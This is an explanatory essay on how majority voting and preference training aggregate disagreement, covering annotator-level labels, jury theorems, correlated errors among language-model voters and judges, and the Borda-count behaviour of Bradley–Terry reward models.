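Publishing the share of votes for each label shows how many annotators disagreed with the majority, but not whether the same people disagreed each time. Suppose 100 annotators all label the same 100 comments, and each comment gets 20 votes for "offensive". The same 20 people may have objected every time, or each annotator may have objected to a different 20 comments. Majority voting would discard all of the 20 people's judgments in the first case and a fifth of everyone's in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need each annotator's labels, which *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* urges developers to publish. To find out who the 20 people are, they also need information about the annotators, which developers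 can't always share safely.

### Do new annotators disagree in the same way?

If minority labels were only mistakes, a fresh group of annotators would not reproduce them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgments each.

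For each pair, they set ten judgments aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which random error around one true answer should produce. The other could combine several bell curves, as expected if people fell into groups with different answers. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments set aside. Most pairs showed a consensus around one answer, but about 20% had a substantial second group, with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted those ten judgments better.

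Some people think swatting something means hitting it forcefully, for example, and others don't. An average of their answers would match neither group's view, and a majority vote would keep only the larger group's answer.

The majority label was also less stable than a gold label should be. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the slider judgments they had collected into categories, the new majority matched the original dataset's label for 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of the mismatch may come from using a slider instead of fixed categories.

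In a follow-up they call exploratory, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs. Disagreement rose with context, with an average variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. This suggests that people don't disagree simply because short sentences lack context and they fill in different details. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could increase random error. But tiredness alone should spread the answers out, not sort them into groups, and the evidence for separate groups was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words.

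### Whose labels disappear?

Majority vote discards more of some annotators' judgments than of others'. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels* compared each annotator's labels with the majority's in eight tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On "joy", the majority represented most annotators about equally well. But when annotators judged whether a text was positive or negative, more than 450 of the 1,481 had a kappa below about 0.3.

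Low agreement may just mean careless work, so the paper also compared groups of annotators in that sentiment dataset. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the typical spread within each group. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. A vote can therefore favour one racial group, but in this dataset most of the variation was between individuals in the same group.

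Annotators' beliefs can matter more. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 US annotators rated 15 social media posts, including five that expressed prejudice against Black people, and answered questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly each characteristic correlated with ratings of those five posts.

| Annotator's characteristic | Correlation with "offensive" rating | Correlation with "racist" rating |
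|---|---|---|
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Wants offensive speech unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racism scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist annotators found the posts. Annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators 3.59. On posts in African American English with no prejudiced content, the two groups' offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly.

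A second study, closer to ordinary annotation, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators who scored high on the racism scale again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues then ran the posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings from annotators who scored high on the racism scale and 0.17 with the ratings from those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot.

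These results complicate the case for keeping every label, because a developer could reasonably decide that people with racist beliefs should not determine what a moderation filter lets through. But under a majority vote, whichever attitude is more common among the annotators sets the gold label, and users of the dataset never learn that a choice was made.

Safety ratings for chatbots raise the same issue. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 US raters each judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and asked them about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. They dropped 19 for poor work, leaving 104. A second collection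 has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

Groups differed in how much their own members agreed, but their ranking depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a standard reliability measure. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when agreement was measured as the share of a group's raters who chose its most popular answer. Neither measure shows whether one group found the conversations less safe than another, but the differences mean that a group's majority label represents its members better in some groups than in others.

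Voting can also change which kinds of content a dataset contains. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied posts that were each labelled by three annotators using 11 types of sexism. They compared the majority labels with "minority" labels, the ones the fewest annotators chose. Five types, including threats, dehumanisation and condescending advice, made up 10.9% of the majority labels and 26.1% of the minority ones. Each annotator could give a post only one label, so when a post was both dehumanising and full of slurs, most chose the label for slurs because they were easier to spot.

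The comparison exaggerates the loss because rare labels tend to be in the minority, so a method that always picks the least popular option is bound to find more of them. The share of these types among all individual labels would be a better baseline. Still, training can widen the difference between majority and minority labels. In a second dataset, 31% of test posts were sexist according to the majority labels and 34% according to the minority labels. A model trained on the majority labels classified 31% as sexist, and the same kind of model trained on the minority labels classified 43% as sexist.

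### Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. The table adapts classifications by Xu and Jurgens and by Sirotkina.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Typical sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator clicks without reading | The annotator's answers change at random | Remove or outvote the label |
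| Unclear instructions | Some annotators mark every slur as offensive, others only slurs aimed at someone | Annotators agree once they know the rule | Rewrite the instructions |
| Ambiguous text | A post may or may not be sarcastic | Annotators can explain both readings | Keep both labels |
| Different values | Annotators understand a joke alike but differ on whether it is acceptable | Each annotator is consistent across similar items | Keep separate labels and record who gave them |

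The boundaries between sources of disagreement are open to dispute. Sirotkina thinks better guidelines can fix disagreement caused by overlapping categories, whereas Aroyo and Welty would say that better guidelines often just hide it. Annotators may also disagree about a single item for several reasons at once.

An agreement score can't separate disagreement from missing labels. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined emotion labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant had named an emotion for only 184 of them. A program that treats the blanks as "no emotion" would report massive disagreement, when this assistant had left most of the passages unlabelled.

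Asking annotators for reasons gives better evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and explain every label, which produced 1,933 explanations. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the same annotators judged two months later whether each label and its explanation were valid, without knowing who had written them. They made 7,732 judgments, four per explanation.

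If annotators reject their own earlier reasoning in a second round, the label was probably a mistake. If they still accept it, and especially if others do too, the label is more likely to reflect a legitimate reading, even if only one person originally chose it. A majority vote would discard a minority label in either case. The second round also helps researchers distinguish difficult items, on which everyone wavers, from stable differences between annotators.

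The method can miss errors, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions may make the same mistake twice, and a fluent explanation may persuade others to accept a poor label. It is also expensive and has proved hard to automate. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic systems that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but it did worse than people. As a cheaper check, Pandya and colleagues asked one expert to review 100 disputed posts from their second dataset. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid, but the standard was generous, since a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it.

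### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Settling annotators' labels by majority vote probably loses a good deal. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose annotators choose between two labels and accidentally pick the wrong one with probability ε. An annotator's answers to the same item on two occasions then differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which equals 25% if ε is about 15%. At that error rate, two people with identical views would also disagree 25% of the time.

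A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators disagree with themselves. If the 25% also applied to HH-RLHF, the preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, two thirds of that disagreement could exist even if all the raters wanted the same thing. That exact figure is unreliable because the 25% comes from other tasks.

Voting reduces this kind of error. With a panel of three who share a view, it would cut the error rate from 15% to 6%. Keeping all the votes instead makes people look more divided than they are. A comment that nobody finds offensive would still get about 15% of votes for "offensive", and one that 20% find offensive would get 29%.

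But developers can reduce the noise without discarding the minority's labels. If they ask some annotators to label the same items twice, they can estimate ε and correct the shares. In the example, subtracting 0.146 from the observed 0.288 and dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.146 recovers the true 20%. The correction assumes that slips are equally common on all items, which is unlikely. Some of the inconsistency may not be error, since a person who sees two good readings of a sentence might choose a different one each time.

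### How much do demographic traits explain?

Despite the findings on race and politics, recording annotators' demographic traits may not be enough for developers to represent minority judgments. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such traits help predict individual annotators' labels. They added components for annotators' demographic groups to models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. They connect this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. For instance, women may rate a comment as more toxic than men do on average, while many individual women rate it as less toxic.

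Orlikowski and colleagues' result is a serious problem for anyone who treats one Black annotator as speaking for Black people, but it does not justify majority voting, because it concerns how to describe the differences between annotators, not whether they exist. The models also learned from each annotator's own labels, which may already contain most of the information that group membership would add. Together with Sap and colleagues' results, the finding suggests that a pool balanced by race, age and gender may still lack the relevant range of beliefs. Xu and Jurgens add that the importance of identity depends on the task, and that it matters more for judging toxicity than for judging how similar two words are.

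### Current practice

Majority voting remains the most common way to settle disagreement between annotators, according to an analysis of dataset construction by Klie, Castilho and Gurevych (2024), cited by Öhman and colleagues. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the habit of treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences need cleaning up. They report that teams resist change because many fear subjective labels will make their models harder to reproduce, and because organisations give data work low status.

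Munir and colleagues write that a majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The evidence on sentiment labels supports a weaker claim, since the racial gap was small and the gender gap was not significant. Their review probably includes more critics of voting than a random sample of papers would, because their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism". The scale of the problem is clearer from a result they cite, in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of toxicity classifications. Most classifications stayed the same, but on a large platform 14% would be a great many posts.

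Disagreement can also disappear before anyone counts votes. Workers who fear losing pay may suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants. Projects also increasingly have a model propose labels and ask people only to check them. Munir and colleagues report that people are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it. Three annotators who approve the same suggestion look unanimous, even if they would have given three different labels on their own.

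## When does a majority vote find the right answer?

A majority vote can be more accurate than any individual voter, which is the main argument for using one to settle labels. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 for voters who meet certain conditions. Annotators meet these conditions on only some tasks. Developers now also take majority votes over language models' answers, but the models often break the conditions by making the same mistakes.

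### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. An odd number of voters, n, each have the same probability p of choosing it. They are also independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. The majority is right with probability

$$M_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If p is above 1/2, this probability rises with every added pair of voters and approaches 1. If p is below 1/2, it falls towards 0.

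| Voters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

To see why, add two voters to an existing group. They can change the result only if the group was one vote from a tie. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and they overturn a right majority if both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful change from that of the helpful one gives

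$$M_{n+2}-M_n=\binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,[p(1-p)]^{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens when p is below 1/2. Starting from one voter who is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the group's accuracy from 60% to 64.8%.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that counting every vote equally is the best possible rule when voters are independent and equally accurate. When accuracy varies, the best rule for choosing between two answers gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The three doctors in the earlier example get weights of 2.94, 0.41 and 0.41, so the most accurate one can outvote the other two.

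### When voters share their mistakes

Independence fails when voters influence each other or rely on the same source. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time, but on half of all questions everyone copies one shared judgement, which is also right 60% of the time. On the other half, they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.6+\tfrac{1}{2}\,M_n(0.6)$$

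This gives the majority an accuracy of 62.4% with three voters and 67.7% with eleven. Adding more voters never raises it above 80%, because on the questions where everyone copies, the majority is no more accurate than a single voter.

Voters can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a trial usually all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, most of them may reach the wrong verdict even if each reasons carefully and independently. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on four questions out of five, but only a 20% chance on the fifth, which is misleading. Each voter's average accuracy is still 60%. The majority of a very large group gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy is about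 80%.

The example illustrates what *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Voters are right more than half the time across all the questions, but their votes aren't independent because their mistakes coincide on the traps. Their votes are independent on any single question, but if that question is a trap, they are right less than half the time. A developer can't tell from the tally that the vote has gone wrong, because a large majority looks the same on a trap as on an easy question.

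### What a vote measures when there is no correct answer

Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the existence of a correct option the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. If no option is correct, p can still stand for the share of a population that favours an option, and the formula then gives the chance that a random sample's majority matches the population's. In the city where 55% of residents say yes to more car-free streets, a panel of three has a yes majority 57.5% of the time and a panel of 101 about 84% of the time. The larger panel is a better opinion poll, but its verdict is not evidence that the city should have more car-free streets.

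Majority rule still has merit as a fair way to decide. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that always gives a winner or a tie and meets three conditions. Anonymity requires the rule to treat all voters alike, neutrality requires it to treat both options alike, and positive responsiveness requires that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter switches to it, that option wins.

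The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the two options have equal votes, swapping them doesn't change the counts, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness means that if one voter then switches sides, the option they switch to wins, and further switches in the same direction can't undo the win. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

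Anyone who rejects majority rule between two options must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, sometimes for good reason. A developer who thinks that missing a threat is worse than removing a joke might flag a post when only one of three annotators objects to it, which breaks neutrality. May's theorem also doesn't account for how strongly people feel or whether the same minority loses every vote.

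### More options and linked questions

With three options, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three city councillors rank the options for the car-free streets.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No |
| Ben | Yes, with exemptions | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes, with exemptions |

Cara opposes the plan, but she would rather have a complete ban on cars than one with exemptions, which she thinks would be impossible to police. Ana and Cara prefer "yes" to "yes, with exemptions". Ana and Ben prefer "yes, with exemptions" to "no". Ben and Cara prefer "no" to "yes". Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it means that no option is "what the majority wants", even though each councillor's ranking makes sense.

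The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the council first votes between "yes" and "yes, with exemptions" and then puts the winner against "no", the result is "no". If it starts with "yes" against "no", the result is "yes, with exemptions". The Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, produces a three-way tie at three points each. Cycles don't arise in the full city, because 55% of residents put the same option first.

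Linked questions cause a different problem, called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a labelling guide defines hate speech as a post that both targets a protected group and demeans it, and three annotators each judge whether a post targets such a group, whether it demeans that group, and whether it is hate speech.

| Annotator | Targets a protected group? | Demeaning? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
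| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three annotators follow the guide, but the gold labels violate it because they mark the post as demeaning and as targeting a protected group, yet not as hate speech. The developer could instead derive the last label from the votes on the two conditions, but the result would be "hate speech", which two of the three annotators rejected. Either way, a model trained on the gold labels would learn something that most annotators didn't believe.

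### Voting among one model's answers

Developers also use majority votes to improve a model's answers. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model works through the same question many times at a temperature above zero, and the software returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 40 attempts per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

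The software samples each attempt separately, so the attempts at any given question are independent, but the model may not be competent enough for a vote to find the right answer. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) notes that an answer with a probability of 35% will probably win if its strongest rival has 10%. But if a wrong answer is the most probable, more attempts make it more likely to win. On a question with two possible answers where the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over eleven attempts is right only about 25% of the time.

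With enough attempts, self-consistency almost always returns the model's most probable final answer, much as greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. On a contested question, a model that usually answers "yes" will then do so almost every time. If a model answers "yes" 55% of the time, "yes, with exemptions" 30% and "no" 15%, a vote among 40 attempts returns "yes" about 95% of the time.

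Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting reduces accuracy on questions that have correct answers. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

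Both results can be true because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. A model that is right 10% of the time on a question can lose at most 10 points, whereas one that gives the correct answer 40% of the time, more often than any other answer, can gain 60. Voting thus made the models more consistent, but on most questions it made them more consistently wrong. The high share of losses is unsurprising for models that got only about a third of the questions right, and stronger models should have fewer. Agreement was also a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its attempts agreed least.

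Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects voting by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one.

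Reasoning concentrated the models' errors, which makes voting less useful, but it also reduced the number of errors. The share of questions on which the models got fewer than half their attempts right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the main maths set, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test. None did better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

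Repeated attempts can all agree on a wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of nine factual errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet recurred in all three further attempts. One was a false account of where ambulances originated. These numbers are tiny, but a single example is enough to show that this can happen.

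### Voting among different models

Asking several companies' models may not solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes even though each company trains its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the other, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after adjustment for similar size and a common developer.

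Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors. But a tempting wrong option makes a vote less reliable regardless of why the models find it tempting.

These shared errors matter when developers use one model to grade another, a common substitute for human annotators. If the judge makes the same mistake as the other model, it marks that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

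A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, for 1,000 sentence pairs, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct label. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

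$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Even an infinitely large panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

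Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the standard was itself a majority vote and people disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a separate test in which judges picked the better of two responses and the correct choice was known. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, though Kohli drew their labels at random from pooled answers instead of following real individuals.

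Dawid and Skene's method, which weights judges by their estimated accuracy, got 70.7% of the sentence pairs right, slightly worse than the plain majority. The method estimates accuracy from how often judges agree, so it can give too much weight to judges who share a mistake.

Other tests found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. By Kohli's formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent votes, while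 three human forecasters would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair, because nobody can tell which member is best without correct answers to check against. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72% was better than picking a judge at random.

Voting across models can also work very well. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model produce 12 solutions to each problem, then compared choosing the most common answer with choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four different models. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest possible with those solutions. That gain is only six problems, but the panel also raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on a larger set of 674 olympiad problems. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was 2.6 points and not statistically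 significant.

The difference seems to depend largely on whether the models that err give different wrong answers. The answer to a competition problem could be any of hundreds of numbers, so models that make different mistakes rarely give the same wrong answer. The models in Liu's panel never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 14.3% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every model that errs votes for it.

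In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on yes-or-no questions covering facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting. They collected 25 answers per question from each model, for a total of 125 votes, and combined them in five ways. None of these methods was consistently more accurate than a single answer. They also showed the models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models made the same choice more often than chance would predict, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason models agree.

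Panels of model judges are most useful where wrong answers are likely to differ. Many labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, offer only two options, so all the judges who are wrong give the same answer. If the models also lean the same way on a contested question, a unanimous panel of nine may reflect one shared leaning instead of nine separate judgements. Developers should therefore check panels against human labels before relying on them.

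### Finding a correct minority

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the correct answer when it gets too few votes to win. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers explain the rule with a simple model in which 60% of people say yes if the true answer is no, and 90% say yes if it is yes. People know these percentages but not which answer is true.

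Suppose both cases seem equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and still expects 66% to say yes. In effect, the people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. Since 60% of people lean towards yes, the average prediction is that 73.2% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

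Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals, its best result, and 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. The art questions show how voting can magnify a shared bias. For a work worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance.

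The rule works only if voters' answers and predictions together contain enough evidence. If everyone has the same misleading evidence, both the rule and the majority vote fail. Someone who wants an option to win can also predict a low vote for it, which makes its support look surprising. Prelec and colleagues recommend guarding against this on controversial topics by rewarding honest predictions.

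So far, the rule has not worked reliably for language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it gave no consistent improvement. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, partly because the test's makers kept questions that earlier models had got wrong. But the rule also needs a minority of voters who know the answer and expect to be outvoted, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among models. Ai and colleagues prove that, on average, the correct answer's lead is no larger under the rule than under majority voting. Their main proof assumes that models' errors are independent given the correct answer, which excludes the shared misconceptions that the rule is meant to overcome.

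On a contested question, there is no correct answer for the "surprisingly popular" rule to find. Suppose residents expect 70% of the city to say yes to car-free streets, but only 55% do. Opposition is then surprisingly popular, at 45% instead of the expected 30%. This shows that residents misjudged their neighbours' opinions, but it doesn't give the city a reason to keep the streets open to cars.

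## How does training on human preferences change which views a model expresses?

Training on human preferences moves a model away from the views common in its training text and towards those its annotators favour. It can also make a view that annotators only modestly prefer appear in almost all of the model's answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses rather than voting on which view an assistant should express, but training combines their choices in a way that matches a well-known voting rule.

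### How comparisons become a reward

Take the request "Please suggest a drink", an example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. One response suggests coffee, another suggests tea, and each annotator picks one. To turn these choices into rewards, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. If the responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

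$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The share of people who prefer a depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, people split evenly. A gap of 1 means 73% prefer a, and a gap of 3 means 95% do.

As in pretraining, the loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. If 60% of annotators choose coffee, the average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 60%, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

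The formula treats annotators as if they all shared the same rewards and differed only by chance. But a 60/40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers coffee, or that 60% of people always want coffee and 40% always want tea. Both cases produce the same data and therefore the same rewards.

### What the reward measures when people disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions given to annotators. In one part of the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another, the more harmless one.

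They prove that with hidden context, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count. For m possible responses, they define it as an average win rate:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, the win rate that the rewards predict for a response, averaged over its opponents, must equal the response's actual average win rate:

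$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = BC(a)$$

If the two sides differed, raising or lowering r(a) slightly would reduce the loss. The left side increases with r(a), and the opponents are the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most customers get slightly better answers, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

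The comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them, so an option can get the higher reward even when it is worse on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which one option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −M to the other 30%, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. People choose with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula, so the 70% pick the first option 73% of the time. Even if the other 30% never pick it, it wins 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If M is 10, its average value is −2.3. Raising M to 100 would make it ten times worse for the people who object but would hardly change the data, because they already reject it almost every time.

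A simple majority vote has the same weakness, but the Borda count can pick a different winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Under the Borda count, a colour gets a point each time a voter prefers it to another colour. Red gets five points against green and two against blue, for a total of 7. Blue gets three against each of the others, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters put blue first.

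Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives rewards of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the actual votes with what those rewards predict.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first colour | Share predicted from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The rewards get each colour's average right, but they get the contest between red and blue backwards.

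Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure, because they think a model should return the majority's favourite when there is one. Red also has some merit, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. They add the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

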